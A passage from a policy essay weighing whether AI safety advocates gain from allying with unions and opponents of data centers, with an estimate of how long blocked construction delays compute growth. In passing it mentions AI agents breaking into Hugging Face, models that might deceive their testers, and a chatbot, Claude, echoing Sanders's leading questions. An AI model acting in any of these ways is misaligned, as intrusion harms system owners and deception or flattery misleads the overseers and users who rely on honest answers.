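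Other unions want construction to stop. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants back the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. Jamie Brown, co-president of the nurses' union, called the spread of data centers a crisis of public health, the environment and workers' rights. The nurses distrust AI partly because some hospitals introduced software that calculated how many hours of nursing each patient needed and automated the handover between shifts. Nurses objected that the software missed things an experienced nurse would notice. They got some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but could not keep them out altogether.

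The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, has tried to accommodate both groups. Its June 2026 convention approved a resolution that acknowledged AI's threat to workers but called "responsible data center growth" possible if union members do the work. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, has described AI as the biggest threat to working people in a lifetime. She wants employers to disclose when AI monitors workers and to leave decisions on hiring, firing and pay to people. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that she cites a survey of about 1,200 workers in which 95 percent wanted people to make those decisions. But she confirmed to Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, that she would not support a data-center moratorium.

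### The American Infrastructure Alliance

On September 28, 2026, five building-trades unions and several companies announced the American Infrastructure Alliance, a joint campaign to defend data centers. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) lists the corporate backers as OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data-center operator that Blackstone owns. The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, ironworkers, sheet metal workers, and insulators. The alliance plans to begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It wants to agree on standards with state and local officials there in 2027 to head off moratoriums.

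The companies have money, and the unions add members who live in the affected towns. When a town board hears that its water is safe, a local pipefitter who drinks that water is harder to dismiss than a technology executive promoting the project. At some packed meetings, union representatives have been the only people to speak in favor of a project. Their presence can also antagonize residents. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained that union members holding signs in the front row had bullied people on their way in.

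The alliance's poll in Ohio found that 67 percent of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably. The numbers reversed when the question included pledges to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The alliance exists to promote data centers, so it has every reason to word the question favorably, and a promise in a poll is easier to believe than one from a developer. But the pledges show what the alliance expects to offer, and none of them concerns the AI models the data centers will run.

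This is also an alliance on a single shared demand, the kind some safety advocates recommend. OpenAI sells software that could replace some union members elsewhere in the economy, and unions have long fought employers over automation. The partners can still work together because both want the permits.

### Choosing which unions to work with

A safety organization that allies with labor on a moratorium therefore takes one group of unions' side against another. If it signs the moratorium coalition's letter, it joins the nurses and flight attendants in opposing the electricians and the AFL-CIO's president. If it declines in order to stay on good terms with the AFL-CIO, it disappoints the unions most willing to confront the AI industry. Prindle Institute (2026) sums up the conflict by asking whether an electrician with a new data-center job should care that some writers and graphic artists are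 losing theirs.

Chief Organizer's *Data Centers and Building Trades* (2026) plays down the split because the building trades are a small part of the labor movement. They do make up a small share of union members, but their influence on votes on data centers is much larger than that share. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told AP that she has struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her bill to regulate data centers because it competes with a union-backed bill that she considers weaker.

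Alliances can shift when the issue is not construction. In 2025 the sheet metal workers' union, SMART, lobbied against the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, warning that it would let big technology companies "operate unchecked" (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). A year later SMART joined OpenAI in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Both positions fit its members' interests, since the ban threatened laws that might protect them and a construction moratorium would threaten their work. A safety organization could therefore have worked with SMART against the ban and still opposed it over a moratorium.

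Safety organizations have already worked with labor on rules for AI itself. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed a joint statement with the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Communications Workers of America, the main union of public employees and the Economic Policy Institute, which published it. The signers ask Congress for a strong federal framework of AI safeguards for working people. The AFL-CIO could sign the statement without opposing construction jobs.

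A law on frontier-model testing would probably not bother electricians either, since data centers get built whether or not outsiders test the models. The building trades' new ties to technology companies may be a bigger obstacle, because union leaders have taken up the companies' argument that the United States must beat China to AI superiority, which is also a standard argument against limits on frontier development. The Teamsters do want restrictions on AI and are fighting several technology companies at once. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes their main demand as a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck, which would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

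A union's leaders and members may also disagree. The AFT, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, is creating a training center for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, says the center will let teachers direct how schools use AI. Lois Weiner, an author and activist in teachers' unions, told Truthout that the leadership made such decisions without an informed debate among members. Despite this funding, the AFT has a resolution calling for strong AI regulation and human accountability. But a safety organization that wants the AFT to lobby for strict limits on Anthropic should find out how much the training center depends on the company.

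### What performers did for SB 1047

Artists mostly want control over their work and their likenesses, and payment when companies use either. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas. In October 2024 thousands of writers, musicians and actors signed a one-sentence statement against training generative AI on creative works without a license. These demands don't limit how capable a model can be, so a company could meet them and still build one that nobody can control.

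Performers nevertheless helped safety advocates in California. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the bill on safety protocols and audits for the largest models, although it contained nothing on copyright or digital replicas. On September 17 Newsom signed two other bills that the union wanted, one protecting living performers from unfair contracts for digital replicas and the other requiring consent for replicas of dead performers. A week later more than 125 people in the entertainment industry, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, published an open letter asking him to sign SB 1047. He vetoed it on September 29.

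Both sides of the alliance debate can cite this episode. The entertainers kept supporting a safety bill after winning their own protections, which suggests that at least some of them cared about the larger danger. But Newsom found it easy to grant the performers' demands while refusing the safety advocates'. The performers also put far more effort into their own cause, giving up months of pay over digital replicas, while they wrote letters about SB 1047.

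The union's later victories have concerned its members' work. In December 2025 Governor Hochul of New York signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA supported. One requires advertisers to disclose when they use synthetic performers, and the other requires companies to get the heirs' consent before using a dead person's digital replica commercially. SAG-AFTRA has since endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it is still willing to support the wider cause publicly. Famous supporters are valuable to safety advocates, who have few of their own. A performer can explain on television why nobody should copy a person without permission, which is easier to explain than why a model might deceive the people testing it.

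### What environmental groups would accept

Food & Water Watch and its partners have asked for a national moratorium since December 2025, when more than 230 organizations signed their first letter to Congress. More than twice as many signed the June 2026 letter. The December letter asked for a halt until regulations protected communities and the environment from the industry's damage. This demand goes further than anything the AFL-CIO wants, and a developer can't satisfy it with small changes to a site. But like New York's halt, the moratorium could end without any change to frontier training.

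Other environmental groups have narrower concerns. The National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from June, points out that campuses can cover thousands of acres, destroy habitat and block wildlife movement. A developer could meet many of these objections by building on a former industrial site, but nearby residents might then object, as they did at the old coke plant in Tonawanda.

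Climate activists oppose data centers partly as a continuation of their earlier campaign. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed at the end of 2025 after Trump's return to power had left it with little influence. Saul Levin, its director of campaigns, turned to fighting data centers (Yoder 2026, *Climate activists take on a new foe*). People like Levin know how to organize, which many safety advocates don't. But they already have their own cause, and the two groups might disagree about a data center that ran entirely on wind power and batteries.

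An opinion article in Common Dreams advises the movement to seek allies among workers who may lose their jobs to AI and people who object to billionaires' political influence. It recommends pairing moratoriums with antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on technology billionaires. The article mentions AI's role in surveillance and harm to mental health, but not loss of control of AI. The movement's strategists evidently already have many demands they could make next, and a safety organization would be asking them to put model testing ahead of causes they have supported for years.

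### Left-wing critics of extinction warnings

Some prominent opponents of the buildout think the safety advocates are wrong about AI. The technology critic Paris Marx, who writes Disconnect, calls a moratorium on data centers essential but rejects much of what Bernie Sanders says in support of one. Marx objects that Sanders believes the industry's publicity. Sanders repeats AI companies' claims that their products will eliminate vast numbers of jobs, transform society and perhaps turn on humanity. He bases policies on these claims, including a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies so that the public can share the wealth. Marx thinks there will be no such transformation, because chatbots match patterns in their training data without understanding anything.

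Marx worries about chatbots that encourage self-harm, sexual deepfakes, addiction, and damage to culture and reliable information. He prefers Ocasio-Cortez's approach, which has focused on the victims of deepfakes and the economic risk of an AI bubble. He was unimpressed by a video in which Sanders interviewed Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and got answers that agreed with the direction of his questions.

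A company can attract investors by describing its product as powerful enough to be dangerous, but that does not explain why people who have no product to sell, or who have left the companies, give the same warning. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to do so. Marx's argument about understanding also misses much of what safety advocates fear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they understood anything in Marx's sense. His criticism of Sanders's conversation with Claude is stronger, since a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence for any policy.

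Safety advocates would find similar views in the campaigns themselves. Messersmith-Glavin's *Everybody Hates Data Centers* describes a fight in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, against a data center for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The University of Michigan's graduate employees' union has joined residents there under the slogan "AI is not inevitable". Messersmith-Glavin fears surveillance, repression and AI that chooses military targets, but he places human extinction among "the most alarmist imaginings", so a safety advocate who shared nearly all of his fears could still seem alarmist to him.

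The Ypsilanti campaign has at least 17 working groups, each doing what it thinks will stop the data center. Members agree not to condemn one another in public, which makes it easier for anarchists to coordinate with Trump voters, who mostly organize separately. A safety organization that felt obliged to correct a partner's figures would find this rule awkward, although a polite correction need not count as condemnation. The rule would also keep partners who think the organization spreads industry hype from condemning it publicly.

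Other writers on the left are more open to the warning, or at least to the policy. Lerner mentions that experts and safety researchers see a threat to "humanity itself", then returns to wages and union strength. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control of AI, not as the final goal. Safety advocates who want a pause could work with that idea, but democratic control would reduce the danger only if voters chose to slow down.

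### A developer makes three concessions

Suppose a company wants to build a data center outside a town and train its next frontier model there. Five groups oppose it. Residents expect higher electricity bills, and an electricians' union local has heard that the contractors will be nonunion. An illustrators' guild objects that the company trained its last model on members' drawings without paying them. A climate group worries about emissions, and a safety organization fears that nobody will be able to control the model.

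Suppose an AI company offers to build its own power plant for a data center, hire union labor and license illustrators' work. Residents who objected because of their electricity bills would no longer have a reason to oppose the project, and the electricians would turn out to support it at the next hearing. The illustrators would be paid whenever the company trains on their drawings, which would give them a small financial interest in further training. The climate group would still object, and more strongly if the new plant burns gas. The safety organization would also still object, but with fewer allies and some new opponents.

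The company will train the same model on the same chips, and the same people will decide whether it is safe to release. A shortage of equipment for the power plant might delay the data center's opening, but that delay would be accidental and not a safety measure.

Each of these concessions has a real counterpart:

- The House voted 417 to 3 in 2026 for a bill that would make data centers cover any extra utility costs they create, as The Western Journal's *AI Companies and Major Unions Join Together for New Data Center Push* reports.
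- The building trades already have their labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle.
- In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It went on developing Claude.

The authors' settlement was very large for a copyright case but small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies are spending on data centers. A developer will often be wise to spend one or two percent of a project's cost if that would end most of the opposition.

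The partners who leave would not be betraying anyone. A union's leaders owe their members a good contract, and they could hardly turn one down because it lacked a clause on model testing. Safety organizations would face the same temptation. One that had campaigned for outside experts to test the model before release might stop attending hearings about noise if the company agreed to the testing. The safety organization is in the weaker position only because the company can most easily leave its demand until last.

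### Whistleblowers with a union contract

Unlike a license payment, a union contract may also protect people who report dangers. In much of the United States, an employer can fire a worker without giving a reason. A union contract usually requires a good reason and lets the worker challenge the firing before an outside arbitrator. Under such a contract, an engineer who saw her company skip a safety test would risk less by reporting it. One reply to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that job security would make whistleblowing more likely even if the union never made AI safety a priority.

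*Unions for AI safety?*, another post on the forum, proposes a union for the people who build AI. Because these workers are hard to replace, they could demand slower and more careful development, and strike if the companies refused. A union with members at several competing companies could slow them all down at once, so none would have to go first.

Several readers doubted that the workers would want this. Some engineers had left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too cautious, and one reader who had spoken with employees at major AI companies thought they were less concerned about safety than their managers. Others observed that unions mainly look after their members. Fossil-fuel workers' unions have defended their industry, and AI workers might do the same, particularly if they owned stock in their employer. The proposal's author replied that having to bargain with a union would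 probably make a company more cautious, even if the workers were no more cautious than management. That seems plausible for working conditions, but for catastrophic risk it depends on whether enough members would give up a bonus to make a model safer for everyone else.

Organizing unions at several companies could also take years, and in the United States a union that wins the votes of only 49 percent of a company's workers gets no right to bargain for them. One commenter therefore suggested a voluntary association of AI workers, modeled on the atomic scientists who organized after the Second World War. It would lack a union's legal protections, but it could begin with a minority and include people in many companies and countries. The 1,200 employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI research did something similar without a permanent organization. Their statement weakens the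 claim that AI workers don't care, although signing alongside OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive took less courage than striking against them would.

The unions that safety advocates could recruit today mostly represent workers who don't develop AI. An electrician can report dangerous wiring in a data center but can't see whether the model running there has learned to deceive its testers. Nurses are better placed because they see how AI affects patients, and they have gotten some hospitals to agree to negotiate over it. A contract that let nurses overrule the software would last longer than a protest and give the hospital practice in keeping people in charge of a machine. But it would cover only a finished product in one workplace, long after the developer had decided how to train and test the model.

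The building trades have influence at an earlier stage. Jacobin suggests that construction unions could use it to make demands of AI companies on safety, jobs and profit-sharing. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters, told AP that refusing to work would achieve nothing because the data centers "would still be getting built", but he also said that his members work on more than 90 percent of the country's data-center projects. If so, companies would struggle to replace them quickly, and his union has more bargaining power than he admits. It could ask OpenAI to accept outside testing as a condition of the next labor agreement. Members would be risking their paychecks over a danger that their leaders have hardly mentioned, so a safety organization would first need to persuade them that the danger justifies that risk.

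## Whether blocking data centers reduces the risks safety advocates fear

A safety organization has reason to side with the nurses against the electricians over a moratorium only if fewer data centers would delay AI that nobody can control. Asterisk calls the idea an attempted "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit computing power, and limits computing power to hold back what AI can do. Either step can fail, since the data center may be built anyway, there or elsewhere, and a company short of computing power may still find enough for its best model.

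Leahy and Alfour want superintelligence banned, but their organization, ControlAI, does not support a ban on new American data centers. They explain in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that such a ban doesn't directly address the risk and would still leave companies able to build dangerous AI.

### What becomes of a blocked project

A developer whose project meets opposition can give up, wait, sue, or build in another county, state or country. Public totals of "blocked or delayed" projects combine most of these outcomes, so learning what developers did requires looking at individual cases.

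Some projects are abandoned at the sites where they were proposed. In Apex, North Carolina, the town council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium and the developer of a 250-megawatt campus withdrew. According to Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, the town turned away a project at a good site, next to a nuclear plant and with plenty of water and power. But we can't tell from a withdrawn application whether the customer rented the same capacity elsewhere. In Box Elder County, Utah, about 4,000 people filed formal objections and the developers withdrew their application, but Richards (2026), in *America Won’t Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas*, reports that the developers planned to try again.

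The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders suspect, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), that campaigns mostly defeat projects that were unlikely to be built. They write that opponents do best against early, speculative proposals, while well-funded projects that are further along can usually overcome opposition. They think AI companies can tolerate losing a significant fraction of proposals. They name only one advanced project that overcame a local rejection, so this is more an informed impression than a finding, but it fits the way developers work. Common Dreams points out that a developer may seek permits for a single data center in four or five places, so opponents could appear to win in four towns while the data center is built in a fifth.

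The same problem affects the largest estimate of what the opposition has achieved. The website Live in the Future reports that Bernstein Research counts 38 gigawatts of planned capacity as "stranded", which is 11 percent of the pipeline, up from between 7 and 9 percent a year earlier. That implies a pipeline of about 345 gigawatts, and developers are very unlikely to build all of it soon. The website also says that 38 gigawatts is 2.5 times the combined capacity of all data centers now operating in the United States, which would put that capacity at about 15 gigawatts. This can't be right, because American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average draw of about 20 gigawatts, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by the Belfer Center.

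### How Saline Township lost

The advanced project that Schneier and Sanders name is in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of about 3,000 people near Ann Arbor. Related Digital wanted to build a data center for Oracle and OpenAI on 250 acres of farmland there, which would draw more than a gigawatt. The township board refused to rezone the land, and the developer and the landowners sued.

They argued that the refusal was exclusionary zoning. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) explains that a local government in Michigan may not completely exclude a lawful, economically viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a demonstrated need. The township quickly settled. It had to let the project go ahead, and in return Related Digital pledged to invest $10 million in the township, protect its water and set up a fund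 to eventually dismantle the site.

By February 2026, builders had been working for weeks. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives nearby and could hear the trucks and backup alarms from inside her house, asked a court to let her join the case to challenge the settlement. The judge refused, partly because the case had already closed, according to WXYZ's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene* (2026).

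The settlement also required the township to grant a tax break. In July, after two meetings at which residents objected, the board tried to limit the break to $4.8 billion of the $43.1 billion the developers now expected to invest. Three days later, the township's lawyer told a special meeting that the settlement didn't allow such a limit. He said that if the project fell behind schedule, the township could owe more than $1 million in damages, and he doubted it had the money. The board gave in and granted the break on the full amount, as The Saline Post's *Saline Hears Legal Threat, Relents to Oracle's Ask for Maximum Tax Break* reports.

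Residents got water protections and the $10 million out of the lawsuit, while safety advocates got perhaps a few months' delay at one site. A refusal may hold up better in the many states that have no rule like Michigan's, but this isn't the only such case in Michigan. In August a developer sued the city of Gibraltar over its one-year moratorium (CBS News, *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*, 2026). In October, Google's one-gigawatt project near the Detroit airport cleared its last major permitting hurdle (House, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*, 2026).

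The federal government can also help developers get around local opposition. Schneier and Sanders note that the Trump administration is willing to override state objections and to use federal land. *Resolved*, a guide for debaters, lists four sites that the Department of Energy has named: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

### The next county and the next country

Masley has the impression that the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. Data centers for training need little beyond power and empty land, and America has a lot of both. He expects all the data center buildings in 2028 to cover about as much ground in total as Disney World. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it.

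Both supporters and opponents of moratoriums argue that data centers blocked in one place get built in another. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that developers respond to local moratoriums by moving to adjacent districts, and that one Memphis project moved across the state line. The institute cites this as a reason for a national halt. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, opposes moratoriums because they slow economic growth, and thinks states have little real control over data centers because another state will build them. Some states are openly competing for the projects. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet his standards, and the state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write them into law, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has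 No Pause Button* (2026).

Projects can also leave the country. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022 because land and energy were short, and construction continued elsewhere in the region. Asterisk reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. It also cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 in five years. The increase would be useful, but it is only about as much as the projects in Saline and near the Detroit airport will add together. Building abroad can also be difficult. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, April 2026) names both the United Arab Emirates and Maine as places where technology companies' plans were upset.

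Developers want speed most. The Carnegie Endowment built a financial model of data centers and found that the time it takes to get one powered and running matters far more to investors' returns than energy prices or tax incentives. This helps explain why a developer whose project is delayed will look elsewhere. It also means that opponents who delay projects are applying the pressure the industry is most sensitive to. If they could delay projects by a year everywhere, moving would no longer help developers.

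### Five to ten hours

Masley cites an estimate by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that stopping all data center construction in one state for a year would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that none of the blocked data centers are built elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic, so the true delay would be shorter. Masley doesn't give the other inputs, but a simple formula shows roughly what they would have to be.

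Let the world's AI computing capacity multiply by a factor *g* every year, and suppose that on some date a share *m* of it is missing because of blocked construction. What remains is 1 − *m* of the capacity there would have been. If it keeps growing at the same rate, then after *d* years it has multiplied by *g* to the power *d*. It reaches the level it should have had on that date when

(1 − *m*) × *g*^*d* = 1,

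and solving for *d* gives the delay in years:

*d* = −ln(1 − *m*) / ln(*g*).

The inputs below are illustrative.

| Share of capacity missing | Delay if capacity grows 1.5-fold a year | Delay if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.4 percent | 87 hours | 38 hours |
| 10 percent | 3.1 months | 1.4 months |
| 30 percent | 10.6 months | 4.7 months |

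The delays are short because the industry is growing fast. At 2.5-fold growth a year, losing almost a third of the world's capacity would set the industry back by less than five months.

At that growth rate, a delay of 5 to 10 hours means that 0.05 to 0.1 percent of capacity is missing. Since 60 percent of the capacity at the end of a year was added during that year, this delay would result if the state with the ban would otherwise have hosted only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the world's new capacity. Narayanan may have reasoned quite differently, for instance by starting with a larger state and allowing for progress that doesn't depend on new chips. But an estimate of hours is reasonable for a state where few companies were building, such as New York before its moratorium.

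In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, and in September he halted their environmental permits. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, writes that the pause put almost 20 percent of the American pipeline at risk of delay, and that the United States got 78 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide in the first half of the year. Lacalle opposes moratoriums, so he has some reason to make them look damaging. If his figures are right and Texas stopped a fifth of American additions for a full year, world capacity would be about 9 percent lower, a delay of 39 days. If developers rebuilt nine-tenths of the blocked capacity elsewhere on time, the delay would be less than four days.

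If a ban on new data centers began today, it would reduce capacity mostly from late 2028. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* says moratoriums won't slow projects already under way, and Lacalle says a 100-megawatt data center takes around 24 months to build in the United States. An advocate who expects superintelligence before late 2028 would therefore gain almost nothing from the ban.

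### Less computing power does not mean equally slow progress

The formula measures a delay in computing capacity, but safety advocates worry about the capability of the models, and the two can differ a good deal. Existing data centers keep running during a moratorium, and chip factories keep producing, so a company that loses one building can still install the chips it ordered somewhere else.

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Suppose, again only for illustration, that improved methods tripled each chip's productivity every year while the number of chips grew 2.5-fold. Useful capacity would then grow 7.5-fold a year, and losing 30 percent of it would set developers back 2.1 months instead of 4.7. The essay *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that the companies would spend a construction freeze doing better research with their existing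 computing power and preparing the energy supply for when building resumes. It concludes that even a year-long freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only months.

But a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, many of which need large numbers of chips. The threefold improvement would then shrink, though nobody knows by how much, and a shortage might also push researchers to look harder for ways to use fewer chips.

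Companies can also move chips between training and inference. Suppose a company uses 40 of its 100 units of computing power to train models and 60 to run them for customers, and blocked construction leaves it with 90. It could raise prices or tighten limits on free users so that its products need only 50 units, and still train the next model on 40. The lost revenue might eventually limit its spending on training, but investors have been willing to cover large losses for the sake of a better model.

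This is one reason Masley thinks restrictions mostly affect inference. Another is that frontier training happens, by his estimate, at about a dozen campuses, many of them far from large numbers of angry neighbors (xAI's Memphis site is the exception). He knows of no successful block at any of them. Restrictions would then be a bad trade for safety advocates, because AI would become slower and more expensive for the public while the most dangerous models kept improving, and people would have less experience of what those models could do.

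The wording of the moratoriums partly counteracts this. Most apply only above a certain size, such as 50 megawatts in New York or 75 in Texas. Companies can fairly easily split inference among several buildings below the threshold, but splitting a large training run is harder because its chips must constantly exchange results. A size limit would therefore favor inference over training at new sites, though it would not restrict existing campuses.

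Inference also poses risks that concern safety advocates. The swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on finished models. Developers also use inference to improve models, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results, and by having AI systems help write the next system's code. If the main danger is AI speeding up its own development, as Amodei now argues, a lasting shortage of computing power for inference could slow that development. But a company would probably cut its customers' use before its own researchers'.

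### Keeping track of the computers

Any agreement to limit frontier training would need inspectors to check that companies complied. Masley considers it lucky that frontier models currently require a small number of gigantic campuses, which give off too much heat to hide. Inspectors can find a one-gigawatt campus from a satellite picture or a power contract and ask what is running inside. If local opposition spread the same chips across twenty 50-megawatt sites, inspectors would have to find twenty buildings, many of which would look like ordinary data centers for banking or video. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk.

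Inspection would also be a problem abroad, since American law gives inspectors no right to enter a data center in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. Asterisk warns that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from having data centers on its own territory. Masley is less sure, because he thinks keeping all of them in one country might make them easier to govern but could also concentrate too much power there.

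So far, companies are still building very large campuses, and they have a good reason to continue because training runs are difficult to split across sites. But technology might disperse computing anyway. Schneier and Sanders think demand for centralized computing may decline as developers make capable models smaller and people run them on their own laptops and phones. If that happens, a campaign against large data centers will become less relevant to AI.

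Advanced chips are a better target for oversight than data centers, because very few companies can make them and a chip factory can't move to the next county. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, argues that people can stop AI but need to target the chips (*The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026). He reads the November results as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself. Asterisk, which opposes the federal moratorium, also singles out the most advanced chips as one of the few inputs that governments can limit. A register of where every large batch of chips is installed would work equally well for one campus or twenty small sites. Town boards can't create such a register, so local campaigns could contribute only by pressuring Congress.

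### If there were nowhere left to move

The case for blocking data centers is much stronger if many places block them at once, because developers can relocate as long as some state has land, spare power and a willing government. It was easier to assume they would find all three before Texas paused its approvals, since Texas was one of the places where developers leaving states like New York would have gone.

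Thomas calculated after the November elections that newly elected governors could pause 41 percent of America's planned data centers. If they all did so for a year, if planned projects are a fair guide to what would have opened, and if no projects moved elsewhere, the world would have about 19 percent less capacity, a delay of about 2.8 months. Some projects would move, but perhaps fewer than in the past. According to the Belfer Center, AI's demand for power already exceeds supply in parts of the country, and companies are delaying projects as a result. A developer that Georgia turned away might have to wait years for a grid connection in Ohio. The permitting act that Congress passed in December is meant to relieve this shortage, so it could undo part of the pauses' effect.

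A lasting slowdown would matter more than a one-time loss of capacity. The formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate after the loss, so the delay stays the same. If opposition and power shortages instead cut the growth of capacity from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year and kept it there, capacity after three years would be only about half of what it would have been, and almost nine months behind. The delay would keep growing by about three months a year. Supporters of an alliance could reasonably say that they are seeking this kind of slowdown, and that the estimate of 5 to 10 hours does not apply to it.

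A national halt would go further. If no new capacity opened in the United States for a year while the rest of the world built as planned, the delay would be a little over eight months by Lacalle's figures. But chips meant for Texas could go to the Persian Gulf instead, which would erase much of the delay. To be effective, a halt would therefore need export controls like those in the federal moratorium bill. Masley also assumes such controls when he makes an exception for a national moratorium.

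Asterisk doubts that the controls would hold forever, because sustained controls encourage other countries to make more efficient chips and build their own supply chains. Lacalle objects more crudely that a moratorium is a gift to China. His own figures weaken that objection for a short halt, though not for one lasting several years. He writes that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that China's main constraint is access to advanced chips. Even if China somehow multiplied its computing power by 2.5 in a year when the United States added none, it would still have only about a third as much.

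A halt could also end in a sudden jump in capacity if chip factories kept producing, because companies could install all the stockpiled chips as soon as construction resumed. Safety advocates would have gained some months, and Asterisk asks what anyone plans to do with them. The time would be valuable if governments used it to set up testing of frontier models or to negotiate with China, but worth little if Congress spent it on electricity rates.

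### How to tell if opposition has begun to bind

The total data center capacity that companies switch on each quarter, compared with what they had planned, is a better measure of the opposition's effect than the number of blocked projects, which rises even if developers build the same capacity elsewhere. If the total falls short nationwide, and the missing projects don't appear in other states within a year or two, the opposition may be limiting the buildout.

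Delays would still have to be traced to local opposition, because data center developers also fall behind when they can't get transformers, grid connections or loans, and a company may prefer to blame its neighbors. The most convincing sign would be chips sitting unused in places where power was available and only the permit was missing. Safety advocates would also want evidence that a leading AI developer had postponed or shrunk a frontier training run because it had nowhere to put the chips. If the only effect were higher prices for customers, that would suggest the shortage had affected inference but not training.

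Masley thinks the companies spend only a small part of their revenue on countering the backlash, which suggests that it doesn't worry them much. OpenAI has joined the building trades in the American Infrastructure Alliance, which suggests more concern, since the alliance exists partly to prevent moratoriums. But a company may pay for a campaign because local fights are expensive and annoying, even if they don't yet threaten its next model.

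## Whether opposition to data centers turns into support for AI safety rules

A campaign against a data center could be worth joining even if it never delays a training run, provided the people in it go on to demand rules for frontier models. The alliance works only if campaigning against data centers makes more people support those rules or makes existing supporters more willing to act. Both sides of the alliance debate cite polls on this, but most of the polls measure why people oppose data centers or, less often, whether they also want AI regulated. Neither kind can show that campaigning has this effect, because residents may have wanted stricter AI laws long before a developer proposed a data center nearby.

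### What opponents give as their reasons

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In August 2025, Heatmap found 43 percent of respondents in favor of a data center near their homes and 42 percent opposed. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. In the August 2026 round, more than six in ten of the 2,045 registered voters surveyed said they would strongly oppose one, NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports.

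Masley noticed that nearly everyone who commented on the Heatmap figures interpreted the backlash as support for their own cause. Critics of big technology companies saw opposition to those companies, people who think AI produces only slop saw opposition to slop, and some safety advocates saw fear of unsafe AI. He suspects most opponents simply believe what they have read about water and electricity, and admits this explanation is convenient for him too.

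Heatmap's totals don't show people's motives, so Masley relied on Gallup, which asked members of its web panel in April 2026 to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five were worried about effects on local life, such as traffic and population growth, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills.

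Fourteen percent expressed a negative view of AI and 13 percent a specific concern about it. Some people may be in both groups, so Masley puts the share who mentioned AI at between 14 and 27 percent. He found very few answers that resembled the safety advocates' case. If Gallup's April answers also describe the 71 percent who opposed a local data center in its March poll, 10 to 19 percent of American adults oppose one at least partly because of AI. That would still be tens of millions of people, although many of them may be thinking of jobs or fake videos.

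Masley also cites a July Fox News poll that asked for a single primary reason, and most answers again concerned the buildings' immediate effects. He withdrew another piece of evidence after a reader checked it. A survey had seemed to show support rising 31 points when voters learned that a data center would recycle its water, but it actually showed that 31 percent of voters became more favorable, by an unknown amount.

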